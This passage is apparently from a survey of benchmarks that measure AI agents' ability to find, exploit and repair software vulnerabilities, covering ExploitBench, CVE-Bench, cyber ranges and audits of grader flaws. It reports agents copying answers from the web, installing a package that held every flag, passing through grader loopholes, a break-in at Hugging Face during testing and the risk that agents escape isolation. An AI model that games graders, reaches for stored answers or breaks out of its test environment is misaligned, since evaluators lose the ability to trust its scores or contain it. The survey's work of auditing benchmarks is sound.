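| Coverage | 2 | Its input runs the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Triggering | 3 | Its input sets off the bug, for example by crashing only the vulnerable version | 37 | 27 | 23 | 5 |
| Control inside the sandbox | 4 | It can locate, read or change chosen objects or memory within V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Control outside the sandbox | 5 | It can locate, read or change memory in the rest of the process | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
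| Control of execution | 2 | It can redirect the program or run its own code | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A program grades every step, without an AI judge. To test whether an agent can read memory, for example, the grader puts a random number in memory and checks whether the agent's code returns it. It runs this test three times, with a different memory layout each time, and gives credit only if the code passes all three. In the main experiment, 429 submissions relied on fixed memory addresses, which an agent might have leaked once or guessed. They got no credit because the addresses changed between rounds.

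A pass-or-fail test of code execution would have hidden most of these differences. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs, and the other eight models would all have scored zero, including GPT-5.5, which only managed to redirect the program. The ladder separates those eight into two groups. Four, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could trigger some bugs but rarely or never gained control of memory. The other four, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often gained control inside the sandbox but almost never got out of it.

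A test that only measured crashes would have understated the gap in exploit development between GPT-5.5, which triggered 27 bugs, and Mythos Preview, which triggered 37. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly found that early comparisons of the two models relied on nearly saturated tests, and that ExploitBench and ExploitGym later showed a large gap in exploit development. Models' abilities to find and exploit vulnerabilities can also improve separately. Anthropic reports that its later model Claude Opus 5 got better at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

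The ladder also shows which bugs are difficult. The public models did best on one type of bug in WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in the browser, and much worse on bugs in the part of V8 that translates JavaScript into machine code. These translation bugs make V8 produce wrong instructions, often without a crash, so asking for a crash is a poor test of whether an agent understands them. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds.

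Partial credit is easy to misread. Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley also works, wrote that GPT-5.5 had bypassed the sandbox about half the time. But in the paper, GPT-5.5 gained control *inside* the sandbox on about half the bugs when it had extra prompts or OpenAI's own harness. It gained control outside the sandbox on only one or two.

The harness made a large difference to how often models gained control inside the sandbox. When Lee and Brumley repeated the experiment with prompts that told a model to submit its work, keep going or wrap up, GPT-5.5 gained control on 22 bugs instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.5 gained that control on 20 bugs and ran its own code on one of them, at about a fifth of the cost per attempt. None of these changes nearly closed the gap with Mythos Preview.

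Even the highest level falls short of a complete attack. An agent that runs code in V8 controls roughly one browser tab, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic article. Lee and Brumley do not test whether an exploit can avoid detection or work when the attacker is unsure of the browser's version.

### The latest scores

The public ExploitBench leaderboard ranks models by the average number of capabilities they show. On May 18, 2026, Mythos Preview led, averaging 9.90 out of 16 with the extra prompts and 9.55 without them, according to AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026).

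In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced much higher scores for its new model. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. On ExploitGym it scored 42.4%, and the next-best result was 30.4%, from a version of Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, Astra solved about 380, compared with the 239 that the models in the original experiments solved together.

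These results are not directly comparable with those from May. OpenAI removed the time limit on ExploitGym, although it believes this made little difference. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the 100% on ExploitBench combines Astra's results from five attempts at each bug. The leaderboard instead gives an average over attempts.

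Astra may also have seen some of the answers in training, since the bugs in ExploitBench are public and people have written about how to exploit them. Lee and Brumley argue that the random memory layouts stop a model from copying a known exploit, but they accept that models remember general techniques. Socket describes a run in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug and recalled a different known bug. ExploitGym's judge is meant to catch such cases, but ExploitBench has no equivalent.

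OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) addresses this concern with a new test built from 20 serious V8 bugs that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it. The new test counts only code execution, includes attacks on official Chrome releases and may contain bugs that nobody can exploit, so the drop from 100% does not measure contamination. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% in a run where it hit fewer of the test's limits. Astra's lead over Sol is therefore even larger on the new bugs than on the old ones, which makes memory of published exploits an unlikely explanation for it.

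Sol's two scores also show that a limit on turns can distort results, because it penalises models that work in many small steps. Lee and Brumley chose a turn limit because a time limit, like the one in ExploitGym, penalises models that happen to run on slow servers.

The table compares the three benchmarks. The newest top scores all come from companies that ran their own systems.

| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Newest top score |
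|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, level 1 | Vulnerable source code, a program to run and a description | A crash in the vulnerable version and none in the patched one | About 97%, TrendAI's system (August 2026) |
| ExploitGym | Source code, compiled program, description and PoC, but no patch | Code execution through the intended flaw | 42.4%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| ExploitBench | Source code, vulnerable and fixed builds, description and patch, but no PoC | Partial credit for 16 capabilities, up to code execution | 100% over five attempts, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

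## Tests of a whole penetration test, in simulated and live networks

CVE-Bench points an agent at one website, and ExploitGym supplies a proof of concept for one flaw. A penetration tester often starts with only a range of network addresses. That range may include hundreds of machines, each running several services (programs that answer requests over the network, such as databases and mail servers), and most of those services have no usable weakness. The tester has to choose where to look and recognise what is exploitable. A password from one machine may open another, so the tester also has to keep track of what each password is for. The findings then go into a report for the client, where false alarms waste people's time.

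Several newer tests cover parts of this work, but none covers all of it.

### Finding the vulnerable service

TermiBench, from Fudan University, tests whether an agent can pick out the weak service on a machine. In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 510 simulated machines, each with one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones. The vulnerable services cover 30 CVEs in 25 programs, all of which let an attacker run code remotely. The agent gets a range of addresses and passes if it obtains a shell, a command line on the target machine. Mai and colleagues describe this goal as full control, but a shell may carry only an ordinary user's rights. Of the 131 shells their agent obtained with the model Qwen3-8B, only 60 had administrator rights.

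The researchers tested agents on 230 of the machines, with five attempts at each. VulnBot, an earlier agent, got into at most 15, and PentestGPT got into none. PentestGPT's result is weak evidence about AI models, because the researchers used an automated version of this advice-giving system, and in more than half of its attempts it ran a scan with a placeholder instead of the target's address.

TermiAgent, the researchers' own agent, did far better. Its best result was getting into 137 machines with Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. With GPT-5, it got into only 91. Much of its success evidently came from the harness, which has a library of more than 2,400 ready-made exploits and a memory that shows the model only the notes relevant to its current step. With Qwen3-30B, TermiAgent got into 118 machines. Without the exploits that the researchers had collected from GitHub, it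 got into 83, and without the selective memory, 39.

In June 2026, Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reported a much higher success rate, from a test on 300 servers. The figure comes from *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* by Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), which shares five authors with the TermiBench paper and also uses 30 CVEs in 25 programs. The researchers built ten servers around each CVE, five that also ran one harmless service and five that also ran three. They gave 19 models the same simple harness, the server's address and three standard tools, including Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made exploits. Each model had three attempts at each server, with a limit of about 40 minutes or 40 steps, and passed if any attempt produced a working shell.

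Gemini 3 Pro Preview got into 69.3% of the servers with one harmless service and 68.7% of those with three. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-72B from 2024, got into 12.0% and 10.7%, which is still better than VulnBot's best result on TermiBench (6.5%). Across all 19 models, the average fell only from about 39% to 36% when the number of harmless services rose from one to three, so a few harmless services on a single machine are apparently a minor obstacle.

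The 69.3% figure mostly measures how well an agent can pick and configure a known exploit. Gemini exploited a flaw that became public after its training data ended, because Metasploit already had an exploit for it. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of failures to limitations of the tools, such as Metasploit having no exploit for the flaw, and another 42% to the model misusing the tools. One agent searched for "ElasticSearch v1.4.2" and found nothing, although a search for "ElasticSearch" would have found the right exploit. The 300 servers also contain only 30 different vulnerabilities, so small differences between models mean little. Tech Times points out that the figure is not a real-world breach rate, since real networks may have monitoring, custom software and defenders who respond.

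### Scoring the report

Every machine in these two tests has a vulnerable service, and only getting a shell counts, so an agent is not penalized for false alarms. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) instead scores what the agent reports. Five of the six authors work for Ethiack, which sells automated penetration testing. In the paper's test, EthiBench, the agent gets a web address and an instruction to find and exploit every vulnerability. Security researchers listed 108 vulnerabilities in three open-source applications: 60 in vuln-bank, 28 in paygoat and 20 in xben-090.

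A language model compares each of the agent's findings with the list. An algorithm then pairs findings with vulnerabilities one to one, so an agent can't gain by reporting the same flaw twice. This grader made about one mistake on 50 findings that experts had already judged.

The grader produces two main scores. Precision is the share of the agent's findings that are real, and recall is the share of the known vulnerabilities that the agent found. If an application has 20 known vulnerabilities and an agent reports 12 findings, of which 9 are real, its precision is 9/12, or 75%, and its recall is 9/20, or 45%. The F1 score combines the two as

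2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives about 56% here.

Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, had the best F1 score of the three systems in the paper, with a precision of about 81%. Strix, a specialised penetration-testing agent running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a precision of about 95% but found fewer vulnerabilities. No system found all the vulnerabilities in a single run.

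In tests by Conde and colleagues, pooling the findings from three runs helped some agents and hurt others. Strix nearly doubled its recall and stayed fairly precise. PentAGI, another specialised agent on the same model, accumulated so many false alarms that its score on a measure that favours precision fell below its single-run average. Pass@k would not reflect these false alarms, because it ignores failed attempts.

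The xben-090 application was originally a CTF-style puzzle with a single flag. According to Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One*, it contains 18 validated vulnerabilities that a flag-based score doesn't count. The post also gives a total of 20, as does the paper, and neither explains the difference. Either way, an agent could capture the flag and miss nearly all the vulnerabilities a client would want to know about.

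Ethiack also reports that its own product, Hackian, beat the other three systems on both F1 and recall. The evaluation is not neutral, because the company controlled the list of vulnerabilities, the runs and the grading. The list grows when experts confirm a finding that was missing from it. If Ethiack used Hackian to draw up the list, it will over-represent the kinds of flaw that Hackian finds. The company acknowledges that readers should distrust such a claim, and it has published the list and the code so others can repeat the test.

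### When the target's responses are false

An agent can report accurately only if it interprets the target's responses correctly, and some defenders plant false information to mislead attackers. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with such deception. The agents attacked Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable online shop, through a program that could alter the shop's responses but left the shop and its flaws unchanged. The researchers ran five models on three flaws, with 15 pairs of runs for each combination of model and flaw, or 450 runs in total. The program altered some responses in only one run of each pair.

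The first flaw was an SQL injection. Whenever an agent used a recognised form of the attack to break in through the login page, the program replaced the success message with "Invalid email or password". The agents took a median of 14 more actions than in the honest runs, but none of the models produced a properly supported report of the flaw.

The agents did much better on the second flaw, a login token that exposed password data. The program removed the data from only one response, so an agent could recover it by logging in again. They obtained the evidence in 45 of the 75 altered runs and reported it correctly in 44 of those. The third flaw let one customer view another's shopping basket, and the program hid it only on the first two tries.

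These differences partly reflect the design, since the SQL injection was the only flaw that the program hid every time. One way around the deception was to write the same attack in an unusual encoding, which the program did not recognise. The experiment also used only one application, but it still shows that a long, busy run is poor evidence that an agent has tested thoroughly.

### Carrying information between stages

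An agent has many more chances to lose track when it attacks a whole network. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review by researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026. The reviewers found that agents can handle separate stages of an attack but often fail when moving from one to the next. Agents use passwords or routes that no longer work, or assign them to the wrong machine. They also accept plausible output as proof that an action succeeded, then pass the error on to other agents. The reviewers attribute most failures in moving between machines to an outdated picture of the network. They recommend that the model that carries out an action should not also judge whether it worked.

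The success rate for complete attacks was 31% on PentestEval, one benchmark in the review. Results like this may already be out of date, because the review covers two years in which models improved quickly. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a small study from September, compared the original PentestGPT with a newer harness running on Claude. In runs with the newer harness, the agent never failed to retrieve information it had stored.

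### Simulated company networks

The strongest evidence that newer models can link the stages comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body. It tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must complete a long chain of steps. According to The Decoder, a range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it.

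In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These networks were small and had no active defenders or defensive tools. The attacker started with access to them, and AISI did not penalise models for setting off alerts.

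AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no planted attack route, so a model has to find one that the builders did not intend. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so the public versions may refuse such a task.

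AISI has also tried models on a staging copy of its own research platform, which is closer to a live system than the ranges are. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to search for faulty settings, and they found and fixed several real problems. Unlike in the range tests, people and models worked together, so the exercise does not show what an agent can do alone.

### A live university network

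The most realistic comparison is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), in which agents and human professionals both attacked a university's live computer science network, with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, paid ten professionals $2,000 each for up to ten hours of active testing. They also ran six existing agents and their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor model sends out helper agents and a separate module checks findings before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

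Each vulnerability earned points for technical difficulty and severity, with a bonus for exploiting it rather than just confirming it. The table shows some of the results.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
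| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| Cy-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| Cy-Agent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall. This rank does not depend much on the scoring formula, since the agent was also second on severity alone and third on both difficulty and the number of valid findings. False alarms were its main weakness compared with the professionals, eight of whom submitted only valid findings. In one case, ARTEMIS received a "200 OK" response and reported that default passwords had worked, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. The share of valid findings measures precision, but recall cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the network contains.

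ARTEMIS could not use graphical interfaces well, which both hurt and helped it. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run code on a Windows machine through a remote-control page, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same page and moved on. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on. Modern browsers would not load the server's page because its encryption was outdated, but ARTEMIS connected from the command line and set its tool to ignore the problem.

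The paper's abstract compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60 an hour. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

The study has several other limits. Penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, so ten hours may favour a fast agent that works on several machines at once. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues used one network and ran each version of ARTEMIS once, so they could not test whether the differences were statistically significant. They also designed the winning agent and the scoring system.

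### Comparison with single-task scores

The same models are largely the strongest in both whole-network tests and single-task benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both ExploitBench and Zero Energy. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym and The Last Ones, although chance could easily explain the difference between 6 and 3 successes in ten attempts. In the 300-server test, success rates also correlated strongly with scores on LiveBench, a general test of language models (0.89 with one harmless service and 0.83 with three).

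The choice of harness made little difference on Cybench's capture-the-flag puzzles but a large one on the university network. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the puzzles and Cy-Agent with the same model solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as Cy-Agent. Its planning and note-taking help much more in a network of thousands of machines than on a puzzle with one, where they add little.

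Single-task scores can also overstate agents' abilities, because they often leave out the search for vulnerabilities. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested the two stages separately on web applications. Agents exploited up to 90% of the vulnerabilities when the researchers gave them accurate information about the target, but their own reconnaissance generally found only about half. Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed. It found each one with at least one of the hint levels, which suggests its main difficulty was recognising the flaws.

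Success on simulated networks may not carry over to a live one. Incalmo, the harness that did so well in simulation, stalled during early reconnaissance at the university and reported nothing. It ran on GPT-5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4, but Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to its rigid task plan.

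## Audits of attack benchmarks

An attack benchmark can record a success when no attack happened (a false positive) or a failure when the attack succeeded (a false negative). CVE-Bench has had false positives, and a security company reports that the benchmark also has a false negative. Other audits have found agents copying the answers to capture-the-flag puzzles.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

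The errors in the agents' favour came to light through a wider review by some of CVE-Bench's own builders. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests in which an AI agent works through a task in many steps. It rests on two conditions:

- Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the skill that the task is supposed to test.
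- Outcome validity means that the grader records a success if, and only if, the agent completed the task.

When a benchmark fails a condition, its scores can be too high or too low. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some requests are impossible to grant, and an agent passes those tasks by leaving the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, the grader could mark correct work as wrong because the live websites behind 13 of its 46 browser tasks had changed.

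The checklist turns the two conditions into specific checks. For example, builders should keep the answers out of the agent's reach, write a program that solves every task automatically, and investigate surprising results in trial runs. Repeated failure on easy tasks may mean the tasks are impossible, and success only on hard tasks may mean they have a shortcut. A third group of checks covers how builders report results and known flaws.

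Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on some aspect of reporting. The only attack benchmark among them was Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag puzzles. It passed every check for both kinds of validity, but it had no protection against contamination and no plan to replace old tasks. The checklist is still in use. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark of research agents from October, reports its results on each part.

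### Two loopholes in CVE-Bench

The checklist's authors also used it to revise CVE-Bench, where they found a failure of each condition.

The first was the forbidden-server loophole, which let an agent pass by contacting the server directly. According to *CVE-Bench v2.0*, the builders noticed it because an agent running on GPT-4o kept passing a fairly complex task that requires the attacker to set up a malicious web server, which was suspicious for such a weak model. In version 2.0, the forbidden server accepts requests only from the web application, a change that affects three tasks.

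The second loophole was in the grading of time-based SQL injection. In this attack, the attacker cannot see the database's answers, so they send a command that pauses the database if a guess is correct, and then time the response. The original grader searched the database's log for the pause command. However, a database can log a command that it never runs. For example, if a query requires two conditions and the first is false, the database skips the second. An agent could therefore pass by putting the pause command where it would be skipped. For the nine affected tasks, version 2.0 instead requires the agent to extract data from a particular column.

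#### How much the loopholes raised scores

According to the announcement, success rates fell by up to 10% after the first correction and by up to 32.5% after the second. Neither figure matches the number of tasks affected, which was three of 40 (7.5%) for the first correction and nine (22.5%) for the second. Falls of 10 and 32.5 percentage points would mean four and 13 tasks.

The contradiction would disappear if the percentages were relative falls, but Zhu, Jin and colleagues round the larger one to 33% and call it a reduction "in absolute terms". *CyberEvolver*'s estimate for the first correction also implies percentage points. The text of the checklist paper gives no denominator, but both percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 40, so the counts of affected tasks may be too low, or the comparisons may include other changes to the benchmark.

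The starting score is also unclear. It must have been at least 32.5% to fall by 32.5 points, but the best agent in the original CVE-Bench experiments reached 13%. The comparison must have used a different agent or a different version of the benchmark. The benchmark version may have been an unpublished draft, because the checklist paper describes the work as improving a benchmark during development.

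Subtracting 32.5 points from a published CVE-Bench score is therefore not a valid correction. The task counts give a safer limit. If they are right, the two loopholes could have added at most 12 successes out of 40, or 30 points. This limit matters most for OpenAI's 90% score for GPT-5.3-Codex, which comes from 34 tasks of version 1.0. If those 34 included all 12 affected tasks, and the model passed each of the 12 only through a loophole, its score without the loopholes would be about 55%. That is an extreme case, because a model that strong could probably carry out many of the attacks without a loophole.

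#### Other changes in versions 2.0 and 2.1

Version 2.0 corrected several smaller errors. In two tasks, the grader had counted a failed login as a success. Several tasks used the same version of LoLLMs, an AI chat application with more than one vulnerability. The builders restricted the application differently in each task so that one attack could not solve them all. They also fixed a problem that could change the result if the grader started before the website was ready.

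In version 2.1, from January 2026, Zhu and colleagues replaced one of the eight goals. Agents must now make the server run a program instead of planting a file on it, because a planted file is often only a step towards running a program. Nine of the original reference exploits worked by creating a file, so the change may make up to nine tasks harder. The vulnerabilities are the same in versions 2.0 and 2.1, but the scores are not strictly comparable.

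### Successful attacks recorded as failures

*The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, September 2026) describes an error that lowers scores on CVE-Bench. Bulanek founded Penetrify, a company that sells AI penetration tests, and found the error while running an agent on the benchmark.

After each attack, the harness queries the grading program to check whether the agent achieved a goal. If the grading program crashes, it returns an error page instead of a verdict. Because that page contains no success result, the harness records a failed attack.

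Bulanek describes three ways for this to happen:

- In the LoLLMs tasks, the grader goes through the list of running programs and crashes if it finds the remains of a dead one, which an attack can leave behind.
- The check for whether the agent can run programs opens a command line on the attacked machine. This loads settings files that the agent may have changed, and a bad setting can make the grader hang until it runs out of time.
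- Some steps have no time limit at all. In Penetrify's tests, one grading step was stuck for hours.

All three are more likely after an attack that damages the system. An agent that achieves nothing leaves the website working, and the grader correctly reports a failure. Bulanek concludes that the benchmark underrates the most capable agents.

There is good evidence that the fault exists, because Bulanek reproduced it without any AI. The reference exploit for one LoLLMs task normally passes. When Bulanek left a dead process on the machine and ran the grader again, the grader crashed even though the exploit had worked. Anyone can repeat this test because that task's reference exploit is public, unlike the other 39.

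The evidence that the fault greatly distorts scores is weaker. Bulanek gives no corrected score and does not count how many successes the grader failed to record. The main example is another LoLLMs task, where the grader crashed in two runs after the agent had reported serious flaws. But an agent can find a serious flaw without achieving any of the eight goals, as Bulanek saw on other LoLLMs tasks. And if a disruptive attack fails and the grader then crashes, the recorded failure is correct.

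Penetrify has an interest in the result, since a more forgiving grader could raise its own agent's score. Its post also gives 13% as the best published result, seven months after OpenAI reported 90%. On the tasks and version that OpenAI used, crashes can't have lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score by more than 10 points. They could have a larger effect in version 2.1. The second fault is in the check for running programs. Running programs became a goal only in version 2.1, so that revision may have introduced the fault.

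Bulanek sent the maintainers a description of each fault and a set of corrections. The most important correction stops the run after a crash so that a person can investigate. Bulanek mentions no reply in the post. As of late July, before Bulanek's report, the public code from Zhu and colleagues showed no updates since January 10, 2026.

### Copied and remembered answers

Even a perfect grader can give credit for an answer that the agent did not work out. The agent may find the answer online during the test, or the model may remember it from training. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) studied both problems in *CTFusion*, using NYU CTF Bench, a set of puzzles from contests held between 2017 and 2023.

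To study copying, researchers gave an existing agent, D-CIPHER, a web search tool. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of what the researchers call cheating. The agent copied the flag from a website or another outside source in 63 cases and followed a published solution in the other eight. Once, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag.

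The copying could explain the whole improvement. The percentages correspond to about 68 solved puzzles without web access and 130 with it, out of 540 combinations of puzzle and model. If all 71 cases of copying led to a solved puzzle, the agent solved only about 59 of the 130 without cheating, slightly fewer than it solved without web access. Still, banning web search would make the test less realistic, since human players also search for known techniques.

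It is harder to measure how much agents rely on remembered solutions. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live contests in 2025, whose new puzzles had no published solutions. They tested three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with two harnesses and up to three attempts per puzzle. The agents solved 6.3% of the live puzzles, compared with 14.4% of the old ones. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets.

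The old puzzles may have been easier. Lee and colleagues found the contests' difficulty ratings broadly similar, but the ratings are imprecise and apply to whole contests. The researchers accept that they cannot separate the effects of difficulty from those of contamination.

They also ran D-CIPHER on the old puzzles with an added instruction not to use prior knowledge of the puzzle. With two models, the number of solved puzzles fell from 49 (13.6%) to 35 (9.7%) out of 360. This is weak evidence of memorisation because the instruction cannot make a model forget a puzzle, it may discourage the model from using legitimate knowledge, and the difference of 14 puzzles could partly be chance.

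In a later survey of the field, He and colleagues confuse these results. They describe the 71 cases as "memorisation events" and report that removing them lowers the success rate by 29 percentage points. The 71 cases came from web searches. The 29% is the relative fall from 13.6% to 9.7% in the separate experiment with the added instruction, a drop of about four percentage points.

#### Checking how an agent got the flag

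A more direct approach is to examine the record of each attempt. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 puzzles from four benchmarks. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Two AI judges then looked for the step at which the agent first exploited the target and checked whether it came before the flag appeared. Human experts checked a sample and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an exploit was genuine.

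Only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags followed a demonstrated exploit, depending on the benchmark. Cybench had the lowest share, 62%, although it had met all the checklist's validity conditions. The checklist covers a benchmark's setup, so it can miss shortcuts that appear only in agents' behaviour.

However, most of the remaining flags were not remembered. Experts reviewed 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning and concluded that the model had worked out 115 of them and recalled only nine from training. In many other cases, the target displayed the flag without requiring an exploit, which is a flaw in the puzzle. Nine probably understates the effect of memory, because an agent that remembers a published method and carries it out looks the same as one that invents it.

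Counting only demonstrated exploits lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. It also changed the models' ranking, which had a correlation of only 0.60 with the original. This score is probably too strict, because it also rejects flags that a model correctly worked out in its reasoning.

### Why attack benchmarks age quickly

Tasks based on real vulnerabilities go out of date faster than most benchmark tasks, because the security industry routinely publishes the answers and later models can learn from them. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark of last year's CVEs tests familiarity with those problems.

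The software also changes as developers patch their programs and add defences, and new types of vulnerability appear that an old benchmark does not contain. Outdated tests can still remain popular. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite datasets for detecting network intruders that were obsolete within two years but widely used for over a decade.

Training on similar tasks can also raise a model's scores, even if it has never seen the exact answers. *CVE-Factory* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds vulnerability tasks, and reports that training a model on such tasks raised its score on a related repair benchmark from 5.3% to 35.8%. At least some of this gain was real skill, since the model also improved on a general test of command-line work.

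Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. They suggest keeping some tasks fixed, to measure progress over time, and adding others from new CVEs and current contests. OpenAI's test of 20 V8 bugs from the summer of 2026 is a small example of using new tasks.

Writing new tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Automation could reduce it. In one trial, CVE-Factory successfully built tasks from 66.2% of the recent vulnerabilities. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that an AI system that writes the tasks may share the blind spots of the agents being tested.

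### Agents that attack the test

An agent that is good at finding weaknesses may find them in the benchmark itself. In most fields, cheating on a test takes a different skill from the one the test measures, but Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that in security the skill is the same. The agent may reach stored answers, interfere with the grader or escape from the isolated environment, and any of these may be easier than the intended task. If the target is a carefully checked encryption program and the test runs on an ordinary computer, the computer is probably easier to attack than the program.

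The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's ExploitGym tests shows that benchmark builders cannot rely on an agent to stick to the intended task. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend keeping the answers and the grader on systems the agent cannot reach, and recording its actions from outside its environment. They also suggest hiding random values in places an honest agent has no reason to visit. If one of these values turns up in the agent's work, the score is invalid.

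Another suggestion is for builders to test a benchmark before release by telling an agent to cheat on it, with a budget of, for example, $10,000. If the agent fails, and agents can solve the real tasks for less, cheating is probably not the easiest way to get a high score. The result would hold only for the agent they used, so they would have to repeat the test as models improve.

### Whether public repair works

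These problems may be a reason to keep benchmarks secret, so that models can't study them in advance. The main argument against secrecy is that errors come to light because a benchmark is public and its builders keep correcting it. CVE-Bench partly supports this. Its builders found the forbidden-server loophole in their own trial runs, which they could have done with a private test. But Bulanek could trace the crashes to particular lines of code only because the grader was public. With a secret grader, Penetrify would have seen a failed attack and could not have shown otherwise. Numbered versions also let readers work out which published scores an error affects.

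A CVE-Bench score is hard to interpret without a version number, because not everyone uses the corrected versions. Inspect Evals' *CVEBench*, a copy of the benchmark for a common testing framework, branched off from an early state of the code, and according to its documentation, the original has changed since. By default, the copy also uses the one-day setting and a system that supports only some of the tasks. OpenAI published its 90% score on version 1.0 the month after version 2.1 came out.

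Zhu and colleagues publish the grader but keep nearly all the reference exploits private. Outsiders can therefore check the code that decides the score, but it is harder for them to tell a weak agent from a broken task. Keeping the exploits private offers less protection as the benchmark ages, because even a corrected grader will give full credit to a model that has memorised how to exploit a vulnerability.

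## Benchmarks that ask an agent to repair a vulnerability

Anyone can confirm that a vulnerability exists by running a working exploit, but no single test can prove that a patch has removed it. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a file server that builds file paths from users' input. An attacker who sends the right path can read files outside the shared folder. The server may have many handlers, functions that each deal with one kind of request. An attacker needs only one with this flaw, but the defender must find and fix every flawed handler without switching off downloads, because delivering files is the server's purpose.

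An attacker needs to find only one harmful input, while a defender has to show that no harmful input remains and that every legitimate one still works. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong patch can pass all of them even when the grader works exactly as its builders intended. The loopholes in the Illinois CVE-Bench were more manageable because its builders could correct the graders once they knew what was wrong.

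Experts can also miss variants of a flaw. *CVE-Factory* describes an SQL injection flaw, CVE-2023-33967, for which the experts' fix covered only MySQL databases. A fix written by AI agents also covered PostgreSQL databases.

### From one test to two

Many older repair datasets scored a patch by how closely it resembled the developers' fix. This method can reject a correct patch that solves the problem differently and accept a wrong one that looks similar. Most benchmarks from 2025 run the patched program instead, but they vary in the information they give the agent and in what they check afterwards.

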